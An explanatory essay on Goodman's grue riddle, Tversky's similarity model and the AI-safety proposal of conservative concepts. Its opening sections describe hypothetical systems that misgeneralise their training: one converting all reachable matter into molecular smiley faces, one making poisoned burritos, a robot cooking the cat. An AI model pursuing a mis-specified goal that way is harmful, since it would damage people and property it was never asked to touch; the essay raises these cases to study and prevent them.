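# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the problem of saying what counts as the same kind as the examples

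## Learning a kind from examples: the question and its vocabulary

The new riddle of induction is a problem about learning from examples that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) raised in the mid-twentieth century. Any set of examples fits many generalisations that disagree about unexamined cases. Goodman argued that we cannot tell from their logical form which generalisations are worth trusting.

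A guessing game with numbers shows the difficulty. One player has a concept in mind and the other asks about numbers one at a time. So far 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the concept, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. The game comes from *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI safety. The page offers four guesses: "odd numbers", "odd numbers between 3 and 19", "primes between 3 and 19" and "only these four". All four fit the seven answers, but they classify some other numbers differently.

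| Guess | 7 | 9 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | in | in | in |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | in | in | out |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | in | out | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | out | out | out |

Far more than four guesses fit the answers. Even if we consider only the whole numbers from 1 to 30, the answers settle seven of them and leave 23 open. Each open number can be included or left out without contradicting any answer, so 2^23 concepts (over eight million) fit. Half of these contain 7. Most of them have no short description in English, which is presumably why nobody playing the game would think of them.

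A *predicate* is a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others, such as "odd number" or "prime between 3 and 19". Its *extension* is the set of things it is true of. Predicates with different wording can have the same extension, as "odd number" and "whole number not divisible by two" do, in which case no example can distinguish them. A *hypothesis*, in the game, is a claim that the concept has the same extension as some predicate.

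To *project* a predicate is to conclude, from examined cases that have it, that unexamined cases have it too. People who have seen only green emeralds project "green" when they expect the next emerald to be green. A predicate is *projectible* if people may properly project it, and "green" is the standard example. In a 1947 letter to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Morton White, Goodman wrote that he could usually tell whether a given predicate was projectible but could not frame an adequate definition (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, 2014).

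A learning program needs two more things before it can play. One is a set of *features*, the measured or learned quantities that describe the examples to it. Suppose the only feature is whether a number is odd or even. From the seven answers, the program can then learn only that odd numbers are in and even numbers are out, and it can't treat 9 differently from 19. If the number's size is also a feature, the program can express all four hypotheses, but it has to list the primes one by one unless primality is a feature too. So the choice of features affects both which hypotheses are available and which of them are short.

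The program also needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. A preference for short descriptions is an inductive bias, and so are a rule of staying close to the examples and, in effect, a fixed list of features. A learner with no bias would have no reason to give one answer about 7 rather than another.

### Why a learner might accept only typical instances

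A player who guesses the wrong concept in a guessing game loses a point, but the consequences can be much worse when a machine uses the wrong concept to decide what to make.

A very early proposal for getting AI systems to pursue what people want was to train them on smiling faces as examples of the kind of outcome to bring about. Arbital describes how this might go wrong. The simplest concept that separates smiling faces from everything else in the training set may involve little more than a certain shape. A powerful system trying to produce as many instances as possible would then do best by making molecule-sized smiley faces, since the same amount of matter yields vastly more of them than of smiling people. In the classic version of the story, the system converts all the matter within reach into these tiny faces. The training set didn't rule this out, because it contained no tiny faces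 labeled "wrong".

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general description of the mechanism. When an objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. With the smiles, shape is among the k variables, while the size of the face and whether there is a person behind it are among the rest. The paper also gives a more everyday example. A system that is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asked for a screwdriver, may produce an extremely tiny one, because tiny ones are cheaper and easier to make.

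An absurdly small screwdriver is easy to spot, but the danger in Arbital's other main example, a burrito, can be invisible. The task is to make a burrito that is safe to eat, and the system has seen five burritos and five things that are not burritos. None of the ten was poisonous, so a simple rule that separates the two groups needs no clause about poison, and a burrito containing botulinum toxin can satisfy it. If the designers add a burrito with botulinum as a negative example, the system might still accept one with ricin. If they add ricin too, it might accept one with radioactive iodine-131, and the designers would have to think of every such poison in advance.

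Toxicity is an *unintended dimension* here, meaning a respect in which the examples did not vary, so they don't settle how the concept extends along it. Better cameras would not help much either, because two burritos can produce identical images even though only one is poisonous. The concept therefore has to cover burritos themselves, not pictures of them.

These cases are a reason to have a learner accept only *typical instances*, meaning cases that count as the same kind as the training examples. The number 9^999 is odd, like 3 and 19, but it is far longer, at 954 digits. A molecular smiley face has the right shape but is otherwise nothing like a smiling person.

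There are other policies besides refusing the odd cases. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announces the research programme that Taylor and her colleagues set out, gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether to cook the cat. The robot could notice that its training never settled whether cats are food, and ask its operator. Or it could assume that doubtful things are not food, since a cooking robot does less harm by treating too few things as food than too many.

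Either way, the robot has to detect that the cat is a doubtful case, and it can fail to do so without anyone noticing. Taylor and her colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did remarkably well until researchers found that all the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken in sunny weather and all those of American tanks under cloud. The network was sorting the pictures by brightness. A Soviet tank under cloud would have been the case to ask about, but nothing in the network would have marked it as doubtful.

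### The proposal to learn a simple and narrow concept

The policy of refusing doubtful cases has a more exact form on Arbital, where the problem is to draw a boundary that is simple, contains the positive examples, and "classifies as few instances as possible as positive". A concept with such a boundary is called a *conservative concept*.

Its author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, according to Arbital's index. He had written it by 19 March 2016, when Paul Christiano (2016), an AI researcher who doubted the idea, quoted the burrito passage in a comment. That May, MIRI (2016) listed conservative concepts among eight problems for a new research programme and thanked both men for contributing many of the initial ideas.

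The definition requires a concept to be both simple and narrow, and these requirements conflict. Simplicity alone leads to "odd numbers", which includes 9^999. Narrowness alone leads to "only these four", and a learner with that concept could never accept a new instance. A burrito-maker with the equivalent concept could not make an acceptable burrito, because it cannot copy any of its five examples molecule for molecule. Yudkowsky wants a concept broad enough to include a sixth burrito but too narrow to include a poisoned one. In the number game he counts both "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "primes between 3 and 19" as conservative, though the second is slightly more complicated and narrower. The definition leaves open how much simplicity to give up for how much narrowness.

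In the smiling faces example, a conservative concept might cover only smiles on the faces of real people who are feeling pleasure. Yudkowsky extends the idea from goals to plans: the system should also produce smiles in ways that resemble how they already come about. He concedes that a system that kept to familiar means might still administer heroin, which is an existing drug, and refrain only from inventing new ones. He offers conservatism as one component of a safe system among others, and claims only that it gets closer to the intended goal than molecular smiley faces do.

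What would the proposal add to ordinary machine learning? One reader asked on the same page whether it comes down to a simple classifier that avoids false positives, which are cases that a classifier accepts and should have rejected. Another comment turned that reading into a formula for the quantity that training should minimise:

loss = 100(1 − λ) · FP + (1 − λ) · FN + λ · R

FP is the rate of false positives (cases wrongly accepted), and FN is the rate of false negatives (cases wrongly rejected). R is a penalty on complicated hypotheses, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of that penalty. A given rate of false positives counts a hundred times as much as the same rate of false negatives, which looks cautious.

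But a program can count its errors only on labelled cases. "Odd numbers" and the other three hypotheses all make no errors on the seven labelled numbers, so the factor of 100 multiplies zero. The choice then depends only on the complexity penalty, which favours "odd numbers", the hypothesis that conservatism was supposed to avoid. The poisoned burrito also adds no errors, since no labelled case contains poison. A reply on the page similarly argues that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers do not know about, so the system should keep very close to the positive examples instead of looking for the simplest way to sort them.

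Conservatism therefore needs a measure of how much a concept covers or how close a new case is to the old ones. It is disputed whether anyone can supply such a measure without first deciding which features count.

### Hume's problem and the question that remains

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume asked what could justify inferring from examples to new cases. Logic cannot, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the next case will break the pattern. Past success cannot either, because relying on it is itself an inference from examined cases to new ones. Hume concluded that no justification exists and that people make the inference out of custom or habit. Goodman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, thought Hume was basically right and the demand for a justification was misplaced. Deduction has no such justification either. People accept rules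 of logic that fit the inferences they find valid, and they adjust the rules and the inferences to each other until they agree. Goodman held that the remaining task for induction was to describe in the same way which inferences people count as good.

Suppose we set aside Hume's question of why anyone should expect a pattern to continue, and assume that unexamined cases will follow the pattern of the examined ones. That assumption doesn't settle whether 9 belongs to the concept, because all the examples fit both "odd numbers between 3 and 19", which includes 9, and "primes between 3 and 19", which doesn't. Goodman used an invented colour predicate called "grue" to ask which pattern we should expect to continue.

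A natural reply is that the learner should look for more of the same kind of thing, and between people this instruction often works. But 9 is the same kind of thing as 3, 5, 13 and 19 if oddness and size matter, and a different kind if primality does. A poisoned burrito is the same kind of thing as the five good ones in shape, filling and smell. Does "the same kind as these examples" mean anything before someone chooses which predicates matter?

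Philosophers have studied the question with thought experiments and arguments, and mathematicians have proved results about what a learner can achieve without preferred predicates. Experimenters have tested which properties people extend from examples to new cases, and how image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models handle cases that their training did not settle.

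## Goodman's grue argument

Goodman begins his argument with two ordinary generalisations in his lecture *The New Riddle of Induction*, which became the third chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men there are too. Yet both inferences have the form "this F is G, so probably every F is G".

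An instance *confirms* a hypothesis, in Goodman's sense, only if it lends credibility to the other instances. One piece of copper is evidence about the rest, but one third son in a room is not evidence about the other men there. Finding him brings "all men in this room are third sons" closer to being established only because it leaves one man fewer to ask. Goodman compares this to checking one part of a claim that combines unrelated matters, such as the flatness of the moon's far side and the weekday on which Elizabeth I was crowned. The date of the coronation settles part of the claim but is not evidence about the moon.

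The contrast was a problem for the philosopher Carl Hempel, who was trying to define confirmation as precisely as logicians define valid deduction. Whether a deduction is valid depends only on its form. From "every F is G" and "this is F" we can conclude "this is G", whatever F and G are. On Hempel's definition, roughly, observations confirm a hypothesis about all cases if it holds for all the examined ones. The definition therefore treats the third-son example like the copper example. Goodman called a hypothesis *lawlike* if its instances can confirm it and accidental if they cannot, and Hempel's definition could not distinguish the two kinds.

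Goodman's invented predicates make a small repair, such as a rule against mentioning particular rooms, look hopeless. Such a rule might be enough if the example of men in rooms were the only problem.

### Grue and the emeralds

Goodman (1946) introduced the first of these predicates in *A Query on Confirmation*, using an example in which someone draws one marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to VE day, when the Second World War ended in Europe, and every marble is red. We would expect the hundredth to be red too. Goodman then defines "S" as true of a marble if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S as well as red, but if the hundredth is also S, it won't be red.

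In the lecture, Goodman replaced the marbles with emeralds and S with "grue". Given a fixed time t, a thing examined before t is grue if and only if it is green, and any other thing is grue if and only if it is blue.

1. Before t, people examine many emeralds and find that every one is green.
2. Each of these emeralds was examined before t and is green, so by the definition each is also grue. "This emerald is green" and "this emerald is grue" report the same observation.
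3. By the rule that instances confirm generalisations, the first set of reports confirms "all emeralds are green". By the same rule, the second set confirms "all emeralds are grue", and to the same degree.
4. Take an emerald that nobody examines before t. It will be green if all emeralds are green. It will be blue if all emeralds are grue.

Under the definition of confirmation, the same observations therefore support two predictions that cannot both be true. Goodman is sure which prediction they really support, but he objects that the definition treats the two alike.

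Retellings often change the definition. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the rival hypothesis as "All emeralds are green before January 1, 2030, and then blue afterwards", which means every emerald would change colour overnight. Under Goodman's definition, no emerald has to change. If all emeralds were grue, those examined before t would be green and the rest blue, and each could keep its colour for ever. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, warns that some proposed solutions work only for the altered version. The philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein asked whether an imaginary Mr. Grue would see things as grue rather than as green. *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* (1981) objects that they misread the definition and that their arguments do not apply to what Goodman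 wrote.

Emeralds are an awkward example because "emerald" means green beryl, which rules out a blue one by definition. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, points this out but keeps the example for tradition's sake, since the argument doesn't depend on emeralds, their colours or the particular t. Hempel accepted the argument and restated it using ravens. In a passage that appears in Hooker's *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel*, he defines a thing as "blite" if someone has examined it before t and it is black, or if nobody has and it is white. Every black raven seen so far is then an instance of "all ravens are blite".

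A predicate can be called *grue-like* if it agrees with the intended predicate on every example seen but differs from it on some others. Such predicates need not be contrived. In the tank parable, "photographed in sunny weather" agreed with "Soviet tank" on every training picture.

### Odd subjects and odd units

A footnote in Goodman's lecture shows that the trouble can come from the subject of the sentence as well as from "grue". He defines "emerose" to apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been grue. This confirms that all emeroses are grue, and so that roses examined after t will be blue, even though the evidence includes no roses.

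A rule that restricted only which properties we may attribute to things would therefore be incomplete. We would also need to know which collections of things to generalise over, and what counts as "the same kind of thing as these examples" depends on both choices.

The 1946 note has a further example, which Goodman credits to Hempel, in which the degree of confirmation depends on what counts as one object. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, an observer would be fairly sure that the next three will be not red, not red and red. If each toss counts as one object, two thirds of the objects have not been red, so one of the formal theories that Goodman was criticising gives the prediction a degree of confirmation of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.15, which seems much too low. If each run of three tosses counts as one object, all thirty-two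 objects have had the pattern "not red, not red, red", and the same prediction gets a degree of 1.

Here the stranger-looking description gives the better answer, so we cannot just forbid unusual groupings. But we cannot always allow them either, because if the ninety-six tosses had shown no pattern, we could count the entire series as one object. The theory would then give a degree of 1 to the prediction that the next ninety-six tosses will repeat the series in the same order.

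### Attempts to exclude grue by rule

The most popular remedy in Goodman's day was to ban hypotheses that mention a particular time, place or object. "All men now in this room are third sons" mentions a room, and the definition of "grue" mentions the time t. Goodman considers three ways of wording the ban.

A ban on hypotheses that explicitly mention a particular time, place or object would allow "all emeralds are grue", because the sentence contains no date. It would also allow the hypothesis that all the men in the room are third sons, once someone invents a single word for those men. Banning every hypothesis that is equivalent to one with such a mention would exclude everything, since even "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". Banning a hypothesis only if all its equivalents contain such a mention would exclude nothing, because a new word can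 always replace the mention.

The puzzle does not depend on time either. In 1946 Goodman gave a second version of S, which is true of marble number 100 if it is not red, and of any other marble if it is red. The numbers are only labels and imply no order. A ban on dates would not rule out this version, though a ban on naming particular objects would, with the difficulties just described.

Another proposal is to exclude *disjunctive* predicates, whose definitions join two conditions with "or". "Grue" looks like a clear case, and so does its partner "bleen", which means "either examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green". This table shows how the four predicates relate.

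| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green things | grue | bleen |
| Blue things | bleen | grue |

English has a word for each row. Now imagine a language whose primitive predicates are "grue" and "bleen", so that it has a word for each diagonal instead. Its speakers could define our colours like this:

- green = examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen
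- blue = examined before t and bleen, or not examined before t and grue

In the table, the grue things examined before t are the green things in the left-hand column, and the bleen things not examined before t are the green things in the right-hand column. Together they make up the whole green row, as the first definition requires. For these speakers, "green" is the predicate whose definition contains an "or" and a date. Whether a predicate is disjunctive thus depends on which predicates a language starts with, so a ban on disjunctive predicates would lead each community to project the predicates its own language starts with.

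The swap works for much more than the word "or". *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) states it generally. Exchanging "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns each pair of definitions into the other, so any formal advantage of "green" has a counterpart for "grue". The swap also answers the objection that green emeralds from before and after t are the same in colour while grue ones are not, because speakers of the other language can define their own word "same", by which the grue emeralds match and the green ones don't.

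Preferring short descriptions fails for the same reason. It favours "green" only in a language that already has a short word for it. In the new language, as Aaronson notes, the ordinary hypothesis becomes "All emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards".

The formal theories required primitive predicates to be logically independent of one another. "Red" and S are not independent, so no single language could take both as primitive, which kept the contradiction from arising within one language. Goodman replied in 1946 that a language that takes S as primitive instead of "red" is equally admissible. In the language with S, the ninety-nine red marbles still support the prediction that the hundredth will not be red.

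Rudolf Carnap, whose theory was one of those under attack, proposed in 1947 to admit only "purely qualitative" predicates, whose meaning involves no particular time or place. He thought we could recognise the simple ones by inspecting their meaning. Goodman answered that he could recognise them only by first asking whether they were fit for induction, which the test was supposed to settle. He agreed that "green" is fit for induction and "grue" is not, but for a person who begins with "grue" and "bleen", the meaning of "green" involves a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two languages are symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactic properties, so no semantic or syntactic criterion can separate the good predicates from the bad.

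Admitting only predicates that a teacher can explain by pointing, without relying on language, may not exclude "grue". A child learns "green" from green things, whereas "grue" seems to require a definition and knowledge of the date. But Hilary Putnam, who wrote a foreword to a later edition of Goodman's book, described an instrument that detects grue. Its light comes on if it is aimed at something green before t or at something blue after t. (To match Goodman's definition exactly, it would also have to recognise things that people had already examined before t.) A teacher could use the light to show which things are grue, and the pupil would not need to know the date.

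The instrument does have a clock inside, as one can object, and a detector for green needs none. But we learn this by investigating light and pigments, not from the form of the word. Another weakness of pointing is that a teacher who points only at green things before t is also pointing only at grue things, so the lesson is the same whichever word the teacher has in mind.

### A recipe for confirming anything

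Goodman claimed that with the right choice of predicate, the same observations would confirm any prediction. He gave examples but no proof. Becker (1977) supplied an argument for the claim in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*. Combining "emerose" with the marbles shows how such a construction can work in general.

Suppose we have examined some things and found that all of them are G. We want "confirmation" that some new thing, b, is Q, where b and Q can be anything at all. Two definitions are enough:

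- F\* is true of the things we have examined and of b, and of nothing else.
- G\* is true of a thing if we have examined it and it is G, or if we have not examined it and it is Q.

Every F\* examined so far is G\*. If instances always confirm generalisations, this confirms that every F\* is G\*. Since b is F\* and unexamined, the generalisation implies that b is Q. Replacing "Q" with "not Q" gives the opposite prediction equal support from the same observations.

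F\* corresponds to "emerose" and G\* to "grue". The recipe requires only that the new case differ in some way from the examined cases, which it always does, since otherwise it would not be new.

The number game from the start works the same way. After seven answers, a player could guess "odd numbers already asked about, and even numbers not yet asked about". This guess fits every answer, but it includes 8 and excludes 7. Each of the more than eight million concepts that fit the answers can be described this way, with its own rule for the numbers nobody has asked about.

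### Whether the puzzle ignores causes

Many people's first reaction is that the argument is a trick, and Briggs (2015) defends that reaction in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*. He argues that we expect the next emerald to be green because we understand that something causes emeralds to be green and we expect that cause to stay the same. He illustrates this by replacing "blue" with "fast", so that a thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or fast and observed after it. Nobody is tempted to predict fast emeralds, and "blue" seems less absurd only because we know of other things that change colour. Leaves, for example, turn from green to red in autumn. Briggs points out that a grue-type prediction about leaves comes true if we pick the right date, and we accept that prediction because we know what turns leaves red.

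This describes well why nobody believes that all emeralds are grue, and it correctly notes that people who make predictions usually know much more than a list of instances. But it has some weaknesses as a reply to Goodman.

Goodman's version of the grue prediction requires only that the emeralds nobody examined before t were blue all along, though Briggs writes as if emeralds would have to change their nature at t. There would have to be two sorts of emerald, and people would have to have found only the green sort before t by a remarkable accident, but no cause would have to stop working. Beryl comes in something like these two sorts. It is green when it contains traces of chromium or vanadium, and blue, as aquamarine, when it contains iron. Someone who had seen only green beryls and concluded that all beryls are green would be wrong, even though "green" is a natural predicate.

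A larger difficulty is that the same construction works for causes as well as colours. Suppose chromium has coloured every emerald examined so far. Then each also fits the description "coloured by chromium if examined before t, and by iron otherwise". To expect chromium in the next stone, we have to project "coloured by chromium" instead. We can therefore know what coloured the past emeralds without knowing which description of that cause to project.

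The word "fast" changes little. Goodman later used "grund", which is true of green things examined up to t and of round things otherwise. An absurd predicate makes it more obvious that we should not project it, but everyone already agreed that we should not project "grue". The autumn leaves support Goodman, since they show a grue-type inference succeeding. If such an inference is reasonable for leaves but unreasonable for emeralds, its form cannot explain the difference.

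Goodman had considered a relative of Briggs's reply, which appeals to what we know about other materials. Pieces of iron all conduct electricity and pieces of rubber all do not, so we have evidence that things made of one material are alike in this respect. That might explain why one piece of copper tells us about the others. But the iron is also evidence for the broader hypothesis that things are alike in conductivity if they are all of one material or all on one desk. From that hypothesis, we could infer that the objects on a desk all conduct or all fail to. We reject the inference because we regard "of one material" as a real similarity between things and "of one material or on one desk" as gerrymandered. That is again a judgement about which predicates to project, at a more general level.

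Norton makes a stronger appeal to facts. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but they don't generally share the grue versions of those properties. This fact breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue" and permits the ordinary inference. A defender of Goodman can reply by translating the fact about gems into grue terms too, along with chemistry and eventually the whole of science, so that every fact favouring "green" has a counterpart favouring "grue".

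Norton replies that if everything is translated perfectly, the two descriptions don't disagree about anything. His example is a night in which all lengths and durations double and all masses halve. Setting gravity aside, the laws of physics keep the same form, and the speed of light and Planck's constant keep the same numerical values. The frequency of the green light an emerald reflects falls from 550 terahertz to 275, which is infrared by the old units. But every clock and prism has changed to match, so no measurement could reveal the difference. Norton takes this to be one world described in two ways, and he thinks the same of a science rewritten throughout in grue terms. Either some fact distinguishes the two hypotheses, and an account of induction can use it, or the hypotheses are equivalent.

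This is a serious objection to anyone who takes Goodman to have proved that no account of induction can prefer "green". Norton attributes the failure to the simple rule that "some As are B" supports "all As are B" for any A and B. He admits that we must then ask how we know the fact about gems, and that the answer will involve further inductions in gemology and chemistry. So the facts help only someone who already has them. The player in the number game has only seven answers, and nothing in those answers favours one way of continuing over another.

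### What a thought experiment can establish

A single imagined case can refute a general rule, so Goodman's argument doesn't depend on anyone actually using the word "grue". The rule here was that the form of an inference decides whether an instance supports a generalisation. The copper and third-son examples have the same form, but only the copper instance supports its generalisation. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, observes that Goodman was identifying a problem and so needed only one example with the minimal ingredients. A solution has to do more than exclude "grue", because a rule that still allowed "blite" or "emerose" would be no improvement.

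Goodman anticipated the objection that nobody uses such predicates. He granted that we get along without a theory of induction in daily life and in science, but said that anyone who wants a theory has to face the cases where it goes wrong. He compared the odd predicates to clinically pure cases of a widespread disease. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," he told his audience, and he gave them an example that used no invented words. Everything they had heard him say came before the final sentence of the lecture, but he hoped they did not conclude that everything they would ever hear him say would come before it.

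The argument cannot show which regularities to trust. Its premise is that we should project "green" and not "grue", and Goodman could rely on this because his readers already agreed. Nothing in the argument would show someone who sincerely projected "grue" that they were wrong, and neither would any emerald examined before t. Roberts disputes even the assumption that the predicate is at fault, holding that all predicates are equal as far as induction is concerned and that the grue inference goes wrong somewhere else. Goodman did blame the predicate, and he looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in *entrenchment*, which is how often people have actually projected a predicate or another with the same extension.

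## Goodman's case against similarity, and the replies

Most people would explain the difference between "green" and "grue" by similarity rather than by how often each word has been used. They would say that green things resemble one another and grue things do not. A green emerald examined before t and a blue one found later are both grue, but they differ in colour, and inventing a new sense of "same" doesn't change how they look. On this view, a learner should project the predicates that group things by real similarity.

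Goodman rejected the idea in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), where he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He listed seven jobs that philosophers had given it and that he thought it could not do:

1. Similarity does not make one thing a picture of another. Two dimes are very alike, but neither is a picture of the other.
2. It does not explain why various marks are all the letter "a". A small "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A".
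3. It does not make two performances the same symphony, or two procedures the same experiment. The score settles the first question and a theory settles the second.
4. It does not explain metaphors such as "a soft sound", since any sound is like soft materials in some way.
5. It does not explain which predictions people make.
6. It does not define qualities, such as colours.
7. It cannot be measured by counting the properties that things share.

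### Prediction

Goodman was confident that the future will be like the past, but he wasn't sure in what way. Suppose some measurements, say of pressure and volume, all lie on a straight line. Another point on that line would be like the earlier ones, but so would a point well away from it, because some curve passes through that point and all the earlier ones.

A small calculation makes this exact. Let the points so far be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and let the question be the value of y when x is 4. The line y = x gives 4. Now consider

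y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The added term is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3, so the curve passes through all three points whatever c is. When x is 4 the term equals 6c, so the prediction is 4 + 6c. That is 10 if c is 1 and −2 if c is −1, and we can get any other value by choosing a suitable c. Each prediction continues a similarity among the three points, because they all lie on the curve that gives it.

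We prefer the line, but we need a reason for preferring that similarity to the others. Goodman suspected that people's habits of prediction supply some of their standards of similarity, which reverses the usual explanation. If he was right, it is circular to say that we project "green" because green things are alike, since they may seem alike in the way that matters partly because we are used to projecting "green".

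### Three discs and three burritos

The sixth stricture concerns attempts to build qualities out of similarity, as Carnap tried to do in 1928. Roughly, we begin with only a record of which pairs of things are alike. We then form the largest groups we can in which every pair is alike, and treat each group as a quality. One group should be the red things.

Goodman's counterexample has three discs, each with two colours. The first is red and blue, the second is blue and yellow, and the third is yellow and red. Any two discs are alike because they share a colour, so the method puts all three in one group and counts that group as a quality, although no colour appears on all three.

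The method can also miss a quality. If every blue thing in a collection is square, and some other things are square too, the method puts the blue things in the larger group of squares and never gives them a group of their own.

A training set can have the same structure as the discs. Suppose a learner's positive examples are three burritos, one with chicken and beans, one with beans and rice, and one with rice and chicken. Every pair shares a filling, but no filling is common to all three. If the learner accepts anything that shares a filling with at least one example, it will accept beans with cheese, but also beans with botulinum toxin, since each shares a filling with two of the three examples. If it instead requires every filling to occur somewhere in the examples, it will reject both the toxin and the cheese. To accept the cheese and reject the toxin, the learner needs information about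 fillings beyond the resemblances among the three burritos.

### Counting shared properties

Any two things have some property in common, so if sharing one property were enough for similarity, everything would be similar to everything else. If similar things had to share all their properties, no two things would be similar.

Counting the properties two things share doesn't measure their similarity if any class of things, however odd, counts as a property. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes: the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a larger finite universe the number is larger, but it is still the same for every pair.

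We could count only the important properties, or weight each one by its importance. Goodman agreed that this was more to the point, but he thought importance varied too much with context and interest to support a fixed measure. His example was luggage at an airport check-in desk. A spectator may notice the shape, size or colour of the bags, while the pilot cares more about weight and the passenger about destination and owner. Suppose there are three bags:

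| | Colour | Weight | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag 1 | red | 23 kg | Paris |
| Bag 2 | red | 8 kg | Tokyo |
| Bag 3 | black | 23 kg | Tokyo |

The spectator groups bags 1 and 2, the pilot groups 1 and 3, and a passenger bound for Tokyo groups 2 and 3, and none of them is mistaken about the bags.

In another of his examples, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid, so the first two look most alike. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. To a thirsty person, the first and third are more alike, and as with the poisoned burrito, the respect that matters is not visible.

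Goodman concluded that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled", because "similar" becomes superfluous once we specify the respect in which things are similar. "These bags are similar in weight" means only that they weigh about the same. Motion is also relative, but we still need the word "moving" to say that a train is moving relative to the platform.

Goodman thought that even simple qualities gave no firm basis for measuring similarity. Many listeners would say that middle C is more like the C an octave above than the D beside it, even though pitches seem to lie on a single scale of frequency, on which the D is much closer. He accepted that laboratory methods could provide a standard measure of such similarities if they agreed with one another. But he thought that these methods would create the measure, not reveal one that ordinary judgments already contained.

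### Tversky's formula

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, offered an exact account of how people compare things. Most earlier models had treated objects as points in a space and similarity as nearness. Tversky doubted that similarity behaves like distance. If a is near b and b is near c, then a cannot be very far from c. But Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, while Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. (A learner that adds each accepted case to its examples could drift in just this way.)

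In his *contrast model*, each object is a set of features. If A is the set of features of object a, and B the set of features of object b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is. The nonnegative weights θ, α and β set how much the shared features and the two sets of unshared features matter.

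Tversky illustrated the idea with block letters whose features are their straight lines. E has four lines, F three and I one. If every line counts as 1 and all three weights are 1, the similarity of E to F is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, and the similarity of E to I is 1 − 3 − 0 = −2. The formula correctly makes E more similar to F than to I.

The weights people give to shared and unshared features can change with the task. Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and asked another group which pair was more different. In the first group, 67% chose the Germanys as more similar, and in the second, 70% chose them as more different. This makes sense if people know many shared and many unshared features of the Germanys, and give the shared ones more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

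When α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. Of 69 people, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. People's similarity ratings of the pairs also tended to be higher in the preferred order, although later experimenters found such differences in ratings only under fairly narrow conditions.

The salience of a feature also depends on which things are being compared. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The first list divided naturally into communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden, while the second divided by geography, which put Austria with Hungary. The effect was unusually large for Austria,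 and the average shift across twenty such comparisons was 9 percentage points. Tversky inferred that people classify things by their similarities but also see more similarity between things that they have classified together.

His model therefore accounts for the baggage example, since the same features can have different salience for the pilot and the spectator. It also makes testable predictions. In one study, 40 people listed features of twelve vehicles and another 48 rated how similar the vehicles were. A version of the model that took account of how many people had listed each feature correlated at 0.87 with the ratings.

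But the model needs a list of features before it can compare objects. Tversky acknowledged that people first extract a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about an object, and then make the comparison. An example shows how much the result depends on the list. It compares an emerald examined before t with two emeralds first examined later, one green and one blue, and counts each feature as 1.

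| Features on the list | Similarity to the later green emerald | Similarity to the later blue emerald |
|---|---|---|
| emerald, green, blue | 2θ | θ − α − β |
| emerald, grue, bleen | θ − α − β | 2θ |
| all five | 2θ − α − β | 2θ − α − β |

If the list contains the ordinary colours, the green emerald is more similar to the examples than the blue one. If it contains Goodman's colours instead, the blue emerald is more similar, and if it contains both sets, the two emeralds tie. We could break the tie by making "green" more salient than "grue", but then we would be assuming the answer.

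*Similarity* (2010), an essay on the blog *Evolving Thoughts*, makes the same complaint in general terms and gives a case where it mattered. In the 1960s and 1970s, some biologists hoped to classify organisms without relying on theory, by having computers group them by measured similarity. But the groups changed depending on which measurements the biologists combined into the main dimensions. They also had to decide how similar two organisms must be to belong to the same group. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while others used 90%, 95% or 99%.

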